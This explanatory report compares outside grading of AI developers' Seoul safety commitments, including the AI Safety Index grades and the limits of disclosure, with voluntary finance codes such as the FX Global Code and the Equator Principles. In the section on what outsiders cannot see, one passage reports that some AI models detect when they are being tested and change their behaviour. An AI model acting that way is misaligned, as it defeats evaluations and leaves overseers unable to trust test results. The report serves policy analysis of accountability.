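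### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes the broadest of these checks about twice a year. It says it aims to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They also sent the companies 35 questions, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied.

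Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew about. They followed written grading scales but could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the domains, and no company got more than a C+.

The table also gives two facts from the index about each company's standing under the Seoul commitments. The overall scores use the American grade-point scale, on which a C is worth 2.0 and an A 4.0. The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December.

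| Company | Signed at Seoul | Framework published | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) |
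| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

Small changes in this table mean little. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, and one passage in the index still lists it as a C+. Between the two editions, the panel also gained a member and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. The fall in xAI's score is large enough to take seriously, but this was also the first time xAI did not answer the survey, so some of the fall may reflect the missing answers.

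The reviewers' comments are more useful than the letters. They noted that OpenAI's leadership can override the internal group that advises on safety, and that xAI's framework names nobody with the authority to act when a model crosses a threshold. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can stop a release without its executives' agreement. They also found that none of the nine had tested its flagship model in human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous.

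Mistral objected to its grade, telling Axios that the institute's approach penalises companies that release their model weights openly, because the businesses that use such models can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that models anyone can examine are a check on the power of a few large developers. This is a fair point about testing, since outsiders can study an open model far more closely than a closed one. It is a weaker answer on the Seoul promises, because Mistral promised to publish a framework and the Seoul text makes no exception for open models. A developer also cannot take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so deciding beforehand what would be too dangerous to release matters at least as much for Mistral as for its rivals.

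A broader objection is that the institute is a campaigning body and marks companies on how far they agree with it. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The institute calls the letter its own in one of the evidence sheets. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Neither indicator has much to do with how safely a company builds its models.

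The institute tries to limit its influence by leaving the grading to the panel and publishing the evidence sheets, so readers can check most of the facts behind a grade. But it keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot see whether one severe reviewer lowered a company's grade. The order of the companies is probably more reliable than the grades. A reader who worries less about extreme risks might give Anthropic a B+, but would probably not put Mistral or DeepSeek above it on the published evidence.

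### What outsiders cannot see

All four checks depend on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also left out some important subjects, such as spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely publish that information.

Even the evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks comes largely from the companies themselves. Anthropic and Meta reported in the institute's survey that they had put most of their frameworks into practice. The index lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs, two years after Seoul. No outsider can confirm either description.

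The survey revealed some information that companies had not publicized. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work on a model only after staff had been using it widely inside the company for some time. That matters because the Seoul text covers a model's whole life, and a dangerous model can do harm before its public release. The four companies that ignored the survey disclosed nothing of this kind.

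Document checks are also a poor guide to Chinese developers. Under Chinese rules in force since 2023, many companies that offer generative AI to the public must register their models and pass a security assessment before release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). A company can therefore have undergone an official assessment that no Western tracker records. The paper also mentions a report that DeepSeek tested its models' ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but did not publish the results. Even so, DeepSeek didn't necessarily deserve a much better grade, because the Chinese rules mostly concern harmful content and security. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to add catastrophic risks. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules and let them decide how much weight to give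 it.

The evidence may be getting worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the leading laboratories are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report. If candid disclosure draws criticism, companies have a reason to say less. Wang and colleagues' method discourages silence by giving it a score of zero, but this only works on companies that care about their score.

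Direct access to a model would not guarantee reliable test results either. The International AI Safety Report found that some models can now tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Bank examiners do not have this problem with a loan book, though a bank's managers might behave differently during an examination.

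### Do official bodies publish a verdict?

AI safety institutes are the official bodies that come closest to examining developers. The British and American institutes have tested some models before release by agreement with the companies, so they can learn things that a safety framework doesn't reveal. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that governments in more countries have set up such institutes. But an institute can find that a model helps with a cyberattack, or that users can get around its safeguards, without judging whether the developer set a sensible threshold or did what it promised in its framework.

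None of the institutes appears to have published a verdict on any company's compliance with the Seoul commitments. They have reason not to, because they depend on developers for access and a company that expected a public failing grade might stop cooperating. The AGORA copy of the Seoul text lets a home government appoint a body to receive confidential details from companies, and that body could well be an institute. But the public would learn nothing from a confidential report, even if the institute found serious problems in it.

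In February 2025, the G7 and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a voluntary reporting framework under the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's programme on advanced AI. Companies fill in a questionnaire on seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident handling, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. Because every company answers the same questions, outsiders can compare the answers more easily than twenty differently organised company frameworks.

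Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had filed reports by June 2026, and these three already disclose the most. Meta, Mistral and xAI had not filed, although all three are based in G7 countries. Neither had the three Chinese companies, whose government is not part of the G7. In September 2025 the OECD published a comparison of the first answers, but the framework relies on disclosure and does not pass or fail companies.

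In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised to bring in external auditors. These auditors would see more, but they will report to the companies' boards. So for now anyone who wants a public judgement on a particular developer has to rely on campaigners and academics.

### Grading companies and grading countries

The Basel Committee publishes verdicts, but they are about countries. The table compares its reviews with the outside checks on AI developers.

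| | Checks on AI developers | Basel Committee reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Unit graded | One company | One jurisdiction's rules |
| Reviewer's access | Public documents, and a survey that companies may ignore | A questionnaire, meetings with supervisors and banks, and summary data from banks |
| Right of reply | Survey answers beforehand; statements to the press afterwards | Comments on the draft, and a reply in the published report |
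| Consequence | Bad publicity | Bad publicity, and questions from peers who will meet again |
| What a good grade proves | The company has disclosed more and planned better than others, in the graders' opinion | The rules match the standard |

Reviewers get better access in the Basel system than in AI because Basel members promised it. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI had not promised to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and they ignored it.

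A right of reply also improves the assessment. The EU's objections appeared beside its grade, and the Committee later moved towards the EU's position on one of them. Mistral made its case to a journalist, so readers of the index will probably never see it. The institute could easily print each company's response in the index, which would make the grades more persuasive.

The two systems are most alike in the consequences of their checks. The EU kept most of its large deviations from the Basel standard after a bad grade. Among AI companies, only Meta's score rose between December and July. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and that more than half of them now take part, when hardly any were interested at first. This shows that some companies care how the index rates them, but it is weak evidence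 that they have become safer.

### Which would catch a failing developer sooner?

Suppose a developer has released a model that crossed one of the developer's own thresholds, and the safeguards are too weak. On the face of it, a company-level check should find this first, because only that kind of check covers the company itself. Jurisdiction-level reviewers assess a country's AI rules, and could find them excellent without examining the developer.

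Outsiders are also faster than peer reviewers. The Midas Project issued its grades nine days after the Seoul deadline, while the Basel Committee's assessment of the EU took about fifteen months. Even the AI Safety Index may be slow for this industry. According to METR, Anthropic issued versions 3.0 to 3.3 of its policy between February and May 2026, and version 3.4 followed soon after the index's evidence cutoff. A review on the Basel timetable would have assessed a document that Anthropic had already replaced several times. Peers can also grade only rules that exist. A country with no law on frontier AI would immediately get the lowest grade, which would be accurate but would not identify the dangerous company.

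The argument for the jurisdiction-level approach starts with a supervisor's power to demand information. In this example, outsiders would know that the model had crossed the threshold only if the developer said so or an employee leaked it. A supervisor can demand the test results and ask for more every few months. Reviewing a jurisdiction's rules would not detect the failure, but it could show years earlier that no authority in that country had the power to ask for the results, or that the law left out internal use of models. Such a review would also cover developers that publish nothing and ignore surveys, as long as they are based in a participating country.

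Outsiders can check a company more easily when its failures leave a public trace. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, analysts could see what had changed because the company had published both versions of its policy. Weak security is harder to see from outside. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Some were probably careless and others had probably just not disclosed their protections, but Wang and colleagues could not tell which were which, as an inspector with access to the building could.

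The most important failures are likely to be hidden, since a developer that knows its safeguards are inadequate has good reason not to disclose it. A supervisor has a better chance of finding these failures. Reviews by other countries are a reasonable way to check that the supervisor has the powers it needs, but, as the Credit Suisse case showed, a poor way to check that it uses them.

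## What does the FX Global Code show about codes signed by firms and backed by central banks?

The FX Global Code is a set of principles for trading currencies, or foreign exchange (FX). Firms sign it voluntarily and promise to follow it in their own business, much as AI companies did with their safety commitments at Seoul. Central banks helped write the Code, signed it themselves and encourage the firms they trade with to sign it too.

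### From the rigging scandals to a code

In 2013 journalists reported that traders at large banks were manipulating benchmark exchange rates. Many customers ask a bank to trade at "the fix", a rate based on trading in a short window each day. Traders at rival banks told one another in chat rooms which orders they held for the fix, then timed their own trades to push the rate in their favour. Regulators fined the banks billions of dollars, and in May 2015 four of them pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to manipulate currency prices.

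Central banks and market participants from 20 jurisdictions wrote the Code to restore confidence in the market after the scandals, according to GlobalCapital's *FX communications under microscope with BIS code of conduct*. They launched the final version on 25 May 2017 and gave firms a year to commit, as FX Markets' *More than 100 participants commit to FX Global Code* reported. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee (GFXC), which they founded at the same time, maintains the Code.

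The committee's members are mostly national or regional groups that can each send an official and someone from the industry. At the June 2026 meeting, New York's two representatives came from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Morgan Stanley, according to the GFXC's *Minutes Global Foreign Exchange Committee Meeting* (2026). Commercial banks therefore help decide what the Code says, whereas they have no seat on the Basel Committee. The June meeting opened with a briefing on competition law, presumably because rival dealers could break it by agreeing on how to trade.

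The GFXC's *FX Global Code* has 55 principles. They create no legal obligations, and a firm that breaks the law cannot use the Code as a defence. Some clearly respond to the scandals. The unacceptable practices in Principle 10, for example, include working with other firms to move the fix against a client and telling others that a particular client is dealing at the fix.

### What a firm declares

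A firm commits to the Code by signing a short form called the Statement of Commitment. The firm declares that it has reviewed the Code, recognises the principles as good practice, is committed to trading in line with them, and has "taken appropriate steps, based on the size and complexity of its Activities", to do so. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, used the same wording when it signed (BIS, 2026).

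Any organisation that regularly trades on the wholesale currency market may sign, including central banks, hedge funds, pension funds, company treasury departments and trading platforms. They can all use one form because of the phrase about size and complexity, although a bank that quotes prices to thousands of clients needs far more controls than a manufacturer that buys dollars a few times a month.

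Each firm decides for itself which steps are appropriate. QIC, an Australian investment manager, told the GFXC in June that it had formed a group from its legal, risk, trading and human resources teams, and that it reassesses itself every three years or when its business changes. Another firm could do much less and sign the same form. This gives firms about as much freedom as "as appropriate" does in the Seoul text. A currency dealer at least measures itself against principles that others helped to write, while a Seoul signatory sets its own thresholds.

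A firm can publish its statement on a public register, such as the one described on the *Public register* page of CLS, which settles currency trades. CLS considers publishing a statement if the firm asks. The GFXC links the registers in a single online index, but neither the index nor the Code provides for audits of firms' claims. In 2021 the GFXC encouraged anonymous trading platforms to show which users had signed. It added that users were responsible for keeping this information accurate and that the platforms were making no claim about users' conduct.

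### The dispute over "last look"

Suppose a dealer offers to sell euros at $1.1000 and a client asks to buy €10 million at that price. In most electronic currency trading, the dealer then gets a "last look", a short interval in which it can accept or reject the request. If the price rises to $1.1002 in that interval, the dealer can reject the trade, and the client has to pay $2,000 more elsewhere. If the price falls to $1.0998, the dealer can accept and earn $2,000 more than it would at the new price. The price is more likely to move the longer the dealer waits, so the dealer can profit from waiting at the client's expense.

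Dealers have a reason to want some check because they show prices to many clients at once. Several clients may try to take the same offer, or a request may arrive after the market has moved. Under Principle 17, a dealer should use last look only to check that the trade is valid (for example, that the client has enough credit) and that the price is still current.

The GFXC first tightened Principle 17 in December 2017. According to FX Week's *GFXC publishes final word on last look*, the committee removed the word "likely" and stated that dealers should not use a client's trading information during the last look window. Two-thirds of the 33 respondents to its consultation had said that trading during the window was inconsistent with good practice. The GFXC kept an exception for dealers that agree to fill the client's order by first trading in the market, as long as they pass everything they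 trade on to the client.

Last look still drew more comments than any other subject when the GFXC surveyed the market in 2019. Respondents wanted to know how long dealers waited and how they checked prices. The next revision, in July 2021, changed eleven principles but not the wording of Principle 17. The GFXC's *Outcomes of the 3-year Review of the FX Global Code* (2021) explains that dealers should now tell clients on what basis they may reject trades and keep records of their reasons. The GFXC also added an example of misconduct, in which a client asks to sell €50 million and the bank sells €50 million in the market during the last look window. The price falls, so the bank takes only €45 million from the client and buys the other €5 million more cheaply.

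A month later, the GFXC published separate guidance, the *Execution Principles Working Group Report on Last Look* (2021). It called any delay beyond what the checks require "contrary to Principle 17" and asked dealers to disclose the minimum and maximum length of the window and whether their price check is symmetric. A dealer with a symmetric check rejects a trade if the price has moved too far in either direction, while a dealer with an asymmetric check tends to accept trades when the price has moved in its favour and reject them when it has moved too far against it. The GFXC allows both if dealers disclose which they use.

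Some market participants called the guidance a "game changer" (trade-press report, *GFXC confirms zero hold times in last look*). But the guidance is not part of the Code, so firms that sign the Statement of Commitment do not promise to follow it. The Full FX's *Has the FX Market Finally Solved Last Look?* also raised the possibility that a dealer could simply describe the extra delay as a risk check. XTX Markets, a dealer, argued in a paper that some rivals' waiting times varied by client and between accepted and rejected trades, and that only profit could explain this (summarised in The Full FX's *XTX Paper Takes Aim at “Invisible Tax” from Hold Times*). XTX competes with the firms it criticised, but clients who keep records of their trades can test the claim.

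The GFXC again made no changes to last look in the latest revision, dated December 2024. The GFXC's *Outcomes of the Three-Year Review of the FX Global Code* (2025) lists changes to five principles. Most concern settlement risk, the danger that one side pays and the other does not. The rest cover how platforms share clients' trading data and what firms should disclose when they trade under a client's standing instructions. The GFXC gave firms up to a year to adjust and asked them to consider renewing their statements. It plans another review in 2027.

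### Why firms sign a voluntary code

Central banks trade currencies themselves, so they can sign the Code as well as promote it. All the central banks of the European Union renewed their statements of commitment in October 2025 and urged firms in their jurisdictions to follow, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European System of Central Banks renews Statements of Commitment to FX* (2025). In an earlier renewal, the Bank of England said it "strongly encourages" its regular trading counterparties to commit, according to FF News' *Bank of England renews its commitment*. A dealer that wants a central bank's business has good reason to treat this as an expectation. Some regional foreign exchange committees also consider the statement when deciding on membership, which gives firms another reason to sign. This is close to orchestration, because the central banks promote a standard they do not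 enforce.

Firms also put some pressure on one another, but not much. In the GFXC (2024) survey, 59% of the 333 respondents required or expected their counterparties to have a Statement of Commitment. Only 21% of those, or about one in eight of all respondents, said they would reduce or stop trading with a firm that had none. Nearly half would decide case by case, and most of the rest said it would make no difference.

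### How the UK regulator gave the Code more force

Much currency trading falls outside British financial regulation. In 2018 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British financial markets, set up a scheme for recognising industry codes in such areas. It first recognised the FX Global Code in 2019. According to the FCA's *Recognised industry codes*, the FCA consults the public on a code, recognises it for three years at a time, and can withdraw recognition if the code no longer meets the FCA's criteria. The FX Global Code's current recognition runs until 3 November 2028.

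Senior managers and most other staff of FCA-authorised firms must "observe proper standards of market conduct", even in unregulated business. Following a recognised code generally indicates that a person has met this duty, though staff may show it in other ways. The FCA does not supervise firms directly against the Code, but it treats codes as one factor in deciding whether to use its enforcement powers.

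A manager who lets traders delay clients' orders could therefore have to answer to the FCA personally. This duty comes from the FCA's own rules, so it applies even if the manager's firm has not signed the Code. When the FCA recognised the 2021 version, it also confirmed with the GFXC that adding extra waiting time to last look is inconsistent with the Code, whatever a dealer calls it. It gave the example of a dealer that prolongs the window to see whether the price will move in its favour. For people the FCA can discipline, this largely closed the loophole that The Full FX had worried about, but a dealer with no staff under British rules faces less risk of punishment.

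### Who has signed, and has conduct improved?

Euromoney's *GFXC plans global index of registers for FX code* reported close to 200 signatories at the 2018 deadline. The later figures come from the GFXC.

| Date | Statements of Commitment |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | Close to 200 |
| July 2021 | Almost 1,100 |
| December 2024 | 1,328 |
| December 2025 | 1,388 |
| June 2026 | 1,549 |

The last increase came partly from adding Indonesia's register to the index, which accounted for 120 of the new entries. The GFXC (2026) also warns that the index may count some firms twice. The GFXC's outgoing chair, Gerardo García of the Bank of Mexico, acknowledged in June that growth had slowed.

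Dealers signed much faster than their customers. In one count, only 12% of 1,162 signatories were customers such as asset managers, hedge funds and companies, up from 9% in 2019, according to *GFXC to entice buy-side code adoption with ESG tie-ups*. Coalition Greenwich, a research firm, found in 2023 that 90% of the companies it surveyed had not adopted the Code and 66% of those had never heard of it. The GFXC has since written to companies in some jurisdictions and is preparing a letter to large investors that have not signed.

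A company that occasionally buys currency is unlikely to rig the market, so it does little direct harm by not signing. But customers who don't know about the Code cannot ask whether their dealers follow it. Hedge funds are a more serious gap because many trade heavily. Only four answered the 2023 survey, so it provides almost no evidence about them.

The survey's findings on conduct are encouraging, but they mostly reflect opinion. Of the respondents, 83% thought the Code had improved the way the market works, and none thought it had made things worse. Firms that answer a survey about the Code are probably keener on it than the rest of the market. García said in Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Risk, Transparency in Focus for Global FX Code Review* (2024) that the Code had helped to inhibit the kind of manipulation seen in the scandals. He may be right, but the fines and guilty pleas probably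 deterred traders too, and the effects are hard to separate.

The answers to more specific questions are less favourable. Of the respondents to whom the question applied, 94% said that their counterparties always or often handled orders fairly and transparently. Only 76% said that their counterparties were always or often transparent about pre-hedging, in which a dealer trades ahead of an order it expects from a client. The GFXC also named last look as an area where good behaviour was less common, as it had been in 2019. The GFXC (2021) "strongly" encouraged dealers and trading platforms to complete standard disclosure sheets, but in June 2026 it was still reporting low use. It attributed this partly to low awareness and partly to the sheets being voluntary and separate from the Code.

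### What would the counterpart be for AI?

Governments do not generally train frontier models, so they could not sign the Seoul commitments alongside the companies the way central banks signed the Code. But they do buy AI, and could refuse to buy from a developer that had not published a safety framework or would not declare that it was following one. If officials put that declaration into the contract, breaking the promise would be a breach of contract. In the United States, a contractor that knowingly makes false claims for payment can also owe three times the government's losses.

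The American government has already used its purchasing power to influence AI models, though for a different purpose. In July 2025 an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directed agencies to buy only language models that met its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. No government appears to have made the Seoul commitments a condition of its contracts. One difficulty is that excluding a leading developer would also hurt the agencies, which want the best models available. A government that badly wants a model may even press its developer to relax safeguards.

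Access to publicly funded computing gives governments less leverage. It matters to universities and small companies, but the Seoul text is mainly about the models of the largest developers, which own or rent their own data centres. Safety testing by government institutes is valuable to developers because the institutes may have expertise that the companies lack. But if an institute refused to test the models of a company that had broken its promises, the public would know less about the models that most need testing. It would make more sense for governments to require testing before they buy a company's models.

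The FCA's method would be harder to copy. British bankers already had a personal duty to observe proper standards of market conduct, so the FCA only had to accept the Code as evidence of what those standards were. Managers at AI developers have no comparable general duty in Britain or the United States, so a government would have to create one before it could use the Seoul commitments this way.

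## What do the Equator Principles show about standards that banks sign without a regulator?

Ten financial institutions launched the Equator Principles in 2003 to address the harm that large projects such as dams, mines and pipelines can do to people and the environment. Each signatory promises not to finance a project unless the borrower meets the relevant requirements. The Principles have 126 signatories, according to their *Signatories & EPFI Reporting* page. They have no official backing comparable to that of the FX Global Code, which central banks promote and the British regulator uses to judge how traders behave.

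The Equator Principles (2020), the fourth and current version, apply only to some lending. They cover project finance, in which lenders expect to be repaid mainly from the project's income, for projects that cost at least $10 million. They also cover corporate loans of at least $50 million that last two years or more, if most of the money is for one project that the borrower controls. They don't cover a loan that an oil company can spend as it likes.

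In most of the world, signatories measure projects against the Performance Standards of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies in developing countries. These standards cover issues such as pollution, working conditions and the resettlement of people who lose their land. In 35 high-income countries, which the Principles call Designated Countries, projects must at least comply with local law.

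### One loan, step by step

Under Principle 1, the bank classifies the project by risk. Under Principles 2 to 6, it must require the borrower to assess the project's impact, comply with the applicable standards, prepare a management plan, consult the people affected and set up a procedure for their complaints. Principle 7 calls for an independent review, Principle 8 for conditions in the loan contract, Principle 9 for monitoring after the money is lent and Principle 10 for public reporting.

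If a company wanted to borrow money for a $600 million copper mine in Zambia that would displace two villages, the mine would belong in category A, which banks use for projects that could do serious harm that is diverse, irreversible or unprecedented. Category B is for projects whose harm would be limited and mostly reversible, and category C is for projects that would do little or no harm.

The company then assesses the mine's likely effects, including the risks from climate change. If the mine would emit more than 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, the company must also analyse lower-emission alternatives. It must give the villagers the relevant documents in their own language and consult them before construction starts.

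An independent consultant reviews all this for the bank. If the consultant finds that the company has offered the villagers only money where the IFC standards call for farmland, the bank and the company agree on an action plan to close the gap. At the German bank Commerzbank, an internal Equator office must confirm that each category A or B project meets the Principles before the bank signs the loan, according to the Equator Principles' *Commerzbank AG (First Year Implementation)* report.

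The loan contract contains covenants, which are the company's promises to obey Zambian environmental and social law, carry out the management and action plans, and report to the bank at least once a year. Outside experts check its reports for as long as the loan lasts. If the company does not provide the farmland, the bank first works with it to fix the breach and gives it a grace period. After that, the bank may declare a default, which usually allows a lender to demand its money back early.

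The bank also has to report publicly every year, but readers learn little about individual loans. The mine would be counted among the category A projects, but the Equator Principles website would name it only if the company agreed. The figures can be brief. The Equator Principles' *ABN Amro (2024)* page reports that the Dutch bank completed 17 project finance deals that year, with one in category A, 13 in B and three in C, all in Designated Countries.

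### What the contract adds

The Principles state that they create no rights for anyone and no liability to anyone, so a bank's promise to follow them is soft law. But when the bank writes their requirements into a loan contract, a court can enforce those terms against a borrower such as a mining company, even though the borrower never signed the Principles. This is similar to a supervisor writing a Basel standard into domestic rules, except that the bank uses a contract and can bind only its own borrower.

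Borrowers seem to take these terms seriously. The law firm Milbank's *The New Equator Principles* (2020) advised lenders and project owners to review the covenants to make sure compliance was feasible. Lawyers also use the Principles beyond project loans. The National Law Review's *EP4 What's New and What's Next* describes a trend towards treating the Principles as a model of "good international standards" where a law, treaty or contract requires such standards without defining them.

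However, only the lender can enforce the covenants. The villagers are not parties to the loan, so they generally cannot sue the company for breaking them. The bank does not have to act either, because under the Principles it only "reserves the right" to use its remedies. A default on a half-built mine could cost the bank a lot of money, so it has good reason to extend the grace period.

### The Dakota Access Pipeline

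The best-known dispute over the Principles concerned the Dakota Access Pipeline, which carries oil from North Dakota to Illinois and crosses under the Missouri River just upstream of the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. In 2016 the tribe and thousands of supporters protested that a leak could poison the tribe's water. Seventeen banks had agreed to lend $2.5 billion for the project. Most had signed the Equator Principles, which let them rely on local law in the United States.

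When banks lent money for the Dakota Access pipeline, the Equator Principles required a project in a Designated Country, such as the United States, to comply with that country's law. The IFC's stricter standard on Indigenous consent did not apply. Several European banks, including ING of the Netherlands, sold their shares of the loan in 2017. The sales protected their reputations but did not stop the pipeline, which opened that June. Even the project's compliance with US law turned out to be uncertain, because in 2020 a federal judge ruled that the US Army Corps of Engineers had approved the river crossing without the full environmental study that the law required.

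Signatories adopted the fourth version in November 2019, and it took effect in October 2020 after a delay because of the pandemic. HSF Kramer's *Adoption of Equator Principles 4* (2019) lists new requirements for Designated Countries, climate risk and human rights among the main changes. Banks must now consider whether the IFC standards could help with a project's particular risks even in a Designated Country such as the United States. If a project affects land that Indigenous peoples traditionally own or use, an independent consultant must compare the consultation with them against both local law and the IFC standard, wherever the project is.

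A bank could probably still finance a similar pipeline. If it is unclear whether the affected people have consented, the consultant advises, but the bank decides whether this is a "justified deviation" from the standard. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New set of Equator Principles fails to act on indigenous rights* (2019) quotes campaigners who saw "no meaningful improvements" in the new text. Before the vote, 312 civil society groups from 58 countries had called for much bolder changes. The campaigners seem too harsh on the consultant's review, which at least creates a record that the bank has to consider, but they were right that the bank makes the final decision.

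### Do signatories lend differently?

The Principles' effect on banks' procedures is easier to show than their effect on projects. Banks such as Commerzbank have specialist staff who can hold up a loan, and Saldinger (2024) reports in *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group* that the Principles are credited with improving project finance policies, particularly in emerging markets. But a bank may have had good policies before it signed, and a policy does not prove that a borrower behaved better.

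The campaign group BankTrack assessed four projects financed by signatories and concluded that all four fell short of the Principles' minimum standards. The projects were coal-fired power plants in Bangladesh and Indonesia, a gas pipeline through Greece, Albania and Italy, and an oil pipeline in Uganda and Tanzania. BankTrack opposes many such projects and presumably chose controversial ones, so its results cannot show how a typical loan turns out. They do suggest that signing the Principles has not kept banks away from disputed projects.

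A fairer test would compare signatories' loans, before and after signing, with those of similar banks that never signed. The banks' annual reports are of little use for this because they count only deals that went through. If a bank refused to finance a dam, or persuaded the developer to move it away from a village, the figures would not show it. The Principles may therefore have had more effect than the published data show, or almost none.

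### What happens to a bank that does not report?

The Equator Principles Association's *Governance Rules* (2022) set out how the association dealt with banks that reported late or didn't pay, before a company, Equator Principles Limited, replaced it in 2024. A bank that was a month late with its report got a written reminder. After two months it got a final reminder, copied to its chief executive. After four months the association removed it from its list of signatories, and the bank had to apply again to return. The association could also remove a bank for not paying its annual fee.

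The rules provided for removing members only for these two failures. They also barred members from financing projects that would not comply, but set no penalty for members that did. A bank could finance a destructive mine and remain a member if it reported the loan on time. The association had no authority to respond to outsiders' concerns about a particular project. In 2024, after a complaint from BankTrack, UN human rights experts wrote to the association about this gap. Some of the people affected can complain under the OECD Guidelines instead.

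The staff who now run the Principles check that a bank's report contains the required information, but not that the information is accurate. This is unsurprising, since the secretariat has the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees and each bank pays £7,500 a year, according to the Equator Principles' *Our Strategy* page. The main safeguard is a review that each full signatory must undergo at least every three years. An independent reviewer examines a sample of the bank's deals, and the bank publishes a summary, according to the Equator Principles website. New signatories spend about 18 months on probation and must pass such a review before they become full members. The AI companies that signed commitments at Seoul did not agree to a review of this kind.

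### Four American banks leave

On 5 March 2024 the Equator Principles website showed that JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo were no longer signatories. *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles* (Jessop, Binnie and Kerber, 2024) reported what each bank said.

| Bank | Reason for leaving | What would stay in place |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | It had its own experts and procedures, so membership was unnecessary | In-house standards aligned with the Principles |
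| Citi | The organisation's restructuring | Its commitment to best practice in assessing project risks |
| Wells Fargo | The organisation's restructuring | Consideration of the Principles "where we deem appropriate" |
| Bank of America | None reported, though it stressed its freedom to make its own risk decisions | The Principles' objectives, in its risk policy |

The Equator Principles did restructure, and from January 2024 members had to become signatories to the new company. The Dutch development bank FMO (2024) left at the same time. But politics probably mattered too, because Republican politicians had been suggesting that banks that joined environmental groups could be breaking antitrust law. Under the Principles, signatories must now make their lending decisions independently and never propose a collective boycott of a client, sector or project.

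Richard Brooks of the environmental group Stand.Earth told Reuters that the four banks were abandoning "a bare minimum set of standards" that banks had written themselves. The banks' assurances are hard to check because a bank that has left no longer has to publish Equator reports or undergo a review every three years. Wells Fargo's wording also lets the bank decide when the Principles matter.

More banks have left since. Nordea, the largest Nordic bank, announced its exit in 2025 and said its own credit process now covered environmental and social risks. Net Zero Investor's *Nordea exits environmental project finance network* called this the year's second departure, after Taiwan's Bank of Kaohsiung. It may be wrong about Kaohsiung, which the Equator Principles (2025) news page lists as joining that March. Baker's *The Main Thing Is to Keep the Main Thing*, a report on the signatories' October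 2025 meeting, says the group had lost North American banks over the past year but gained others, notably in Asia. Even so, the total has fallen from the 140 that FMO mentioned when it left.

The Principles have held up better than the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members promised to set targets for cutting emissions. American and then Canadian banks left the alliance, and the remaining members voted to close it in 2025, according to Castanet's *Mark Carney-launched Net-Zero Banking Alliance votes to shut down*. Royal Bank of Canada and CIBC quit in January 2025 but still filed Equator reports for that year. One likely reason is that the Principles do not ask a bank to give up any line of business. The Equator Principles' *Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce (CIBC) (2025)* report includes a loan for Louisiana LNG, in the oil and gas category.

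Signing can also help a bank raise money. Senegal's national development bank became a full signatory on 1 September 2026 and expects this to help it obtain funds from lenders that require strict environmental and social standards, according to allAfrica's *Finance responsable*.

### Has any regulator adopted the Principles?

No bank regulator appears to have made the Principles themselves binding. Public bodies have signed them, but as lenders. For example, UK Export Finance (UKEF), the British government's export credit agency, helps foreign buyers pay for British goods and services. It reported seven deals under the Principles for 2024.

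Regulators have written their own rules on some of the same subjects as the Equator Principles. FMO gave this as a reason for leaving, because European and national law increasingly covered what the Principles required. A voluntary standard can therefore lose members when law comes to include its requirements, as well as when political support weakens. The difference matters to people near a project, since a bank that leaves because of new law must still obey that law.

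### Comparison with the Seoul commitments

A bank can leave the Equator Principles by writing to the organisation. A developer that signed the Seoul commitments can stay in them and still weaken its safety framework, by publishing the change and its reasons. Both can therefore escape an inconvenient promise if they accept some bad publicity.

The Principles give banks a shared standard, which the AI frameworks lack. Two banks considering the Zambian mine would use the same IFC text, and so could a critic. Under the Seoul text, by contrast, two developers with equally dangerous models can set different thresholds and both comply. When JPMorgan says that its in-house standards remain aligned with the Principles, outsiders at least know which standard it means.

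The signatories rely on a standard they do not control. The IFC is revising its Performance Standards, and Baker, who heads an association of impact assessors, described an obvious tension between calls for more attention to climate and human rights and the American administration's hostility to both. If the IFC weakened its standards, the minimum for projects in most countries would also fall.

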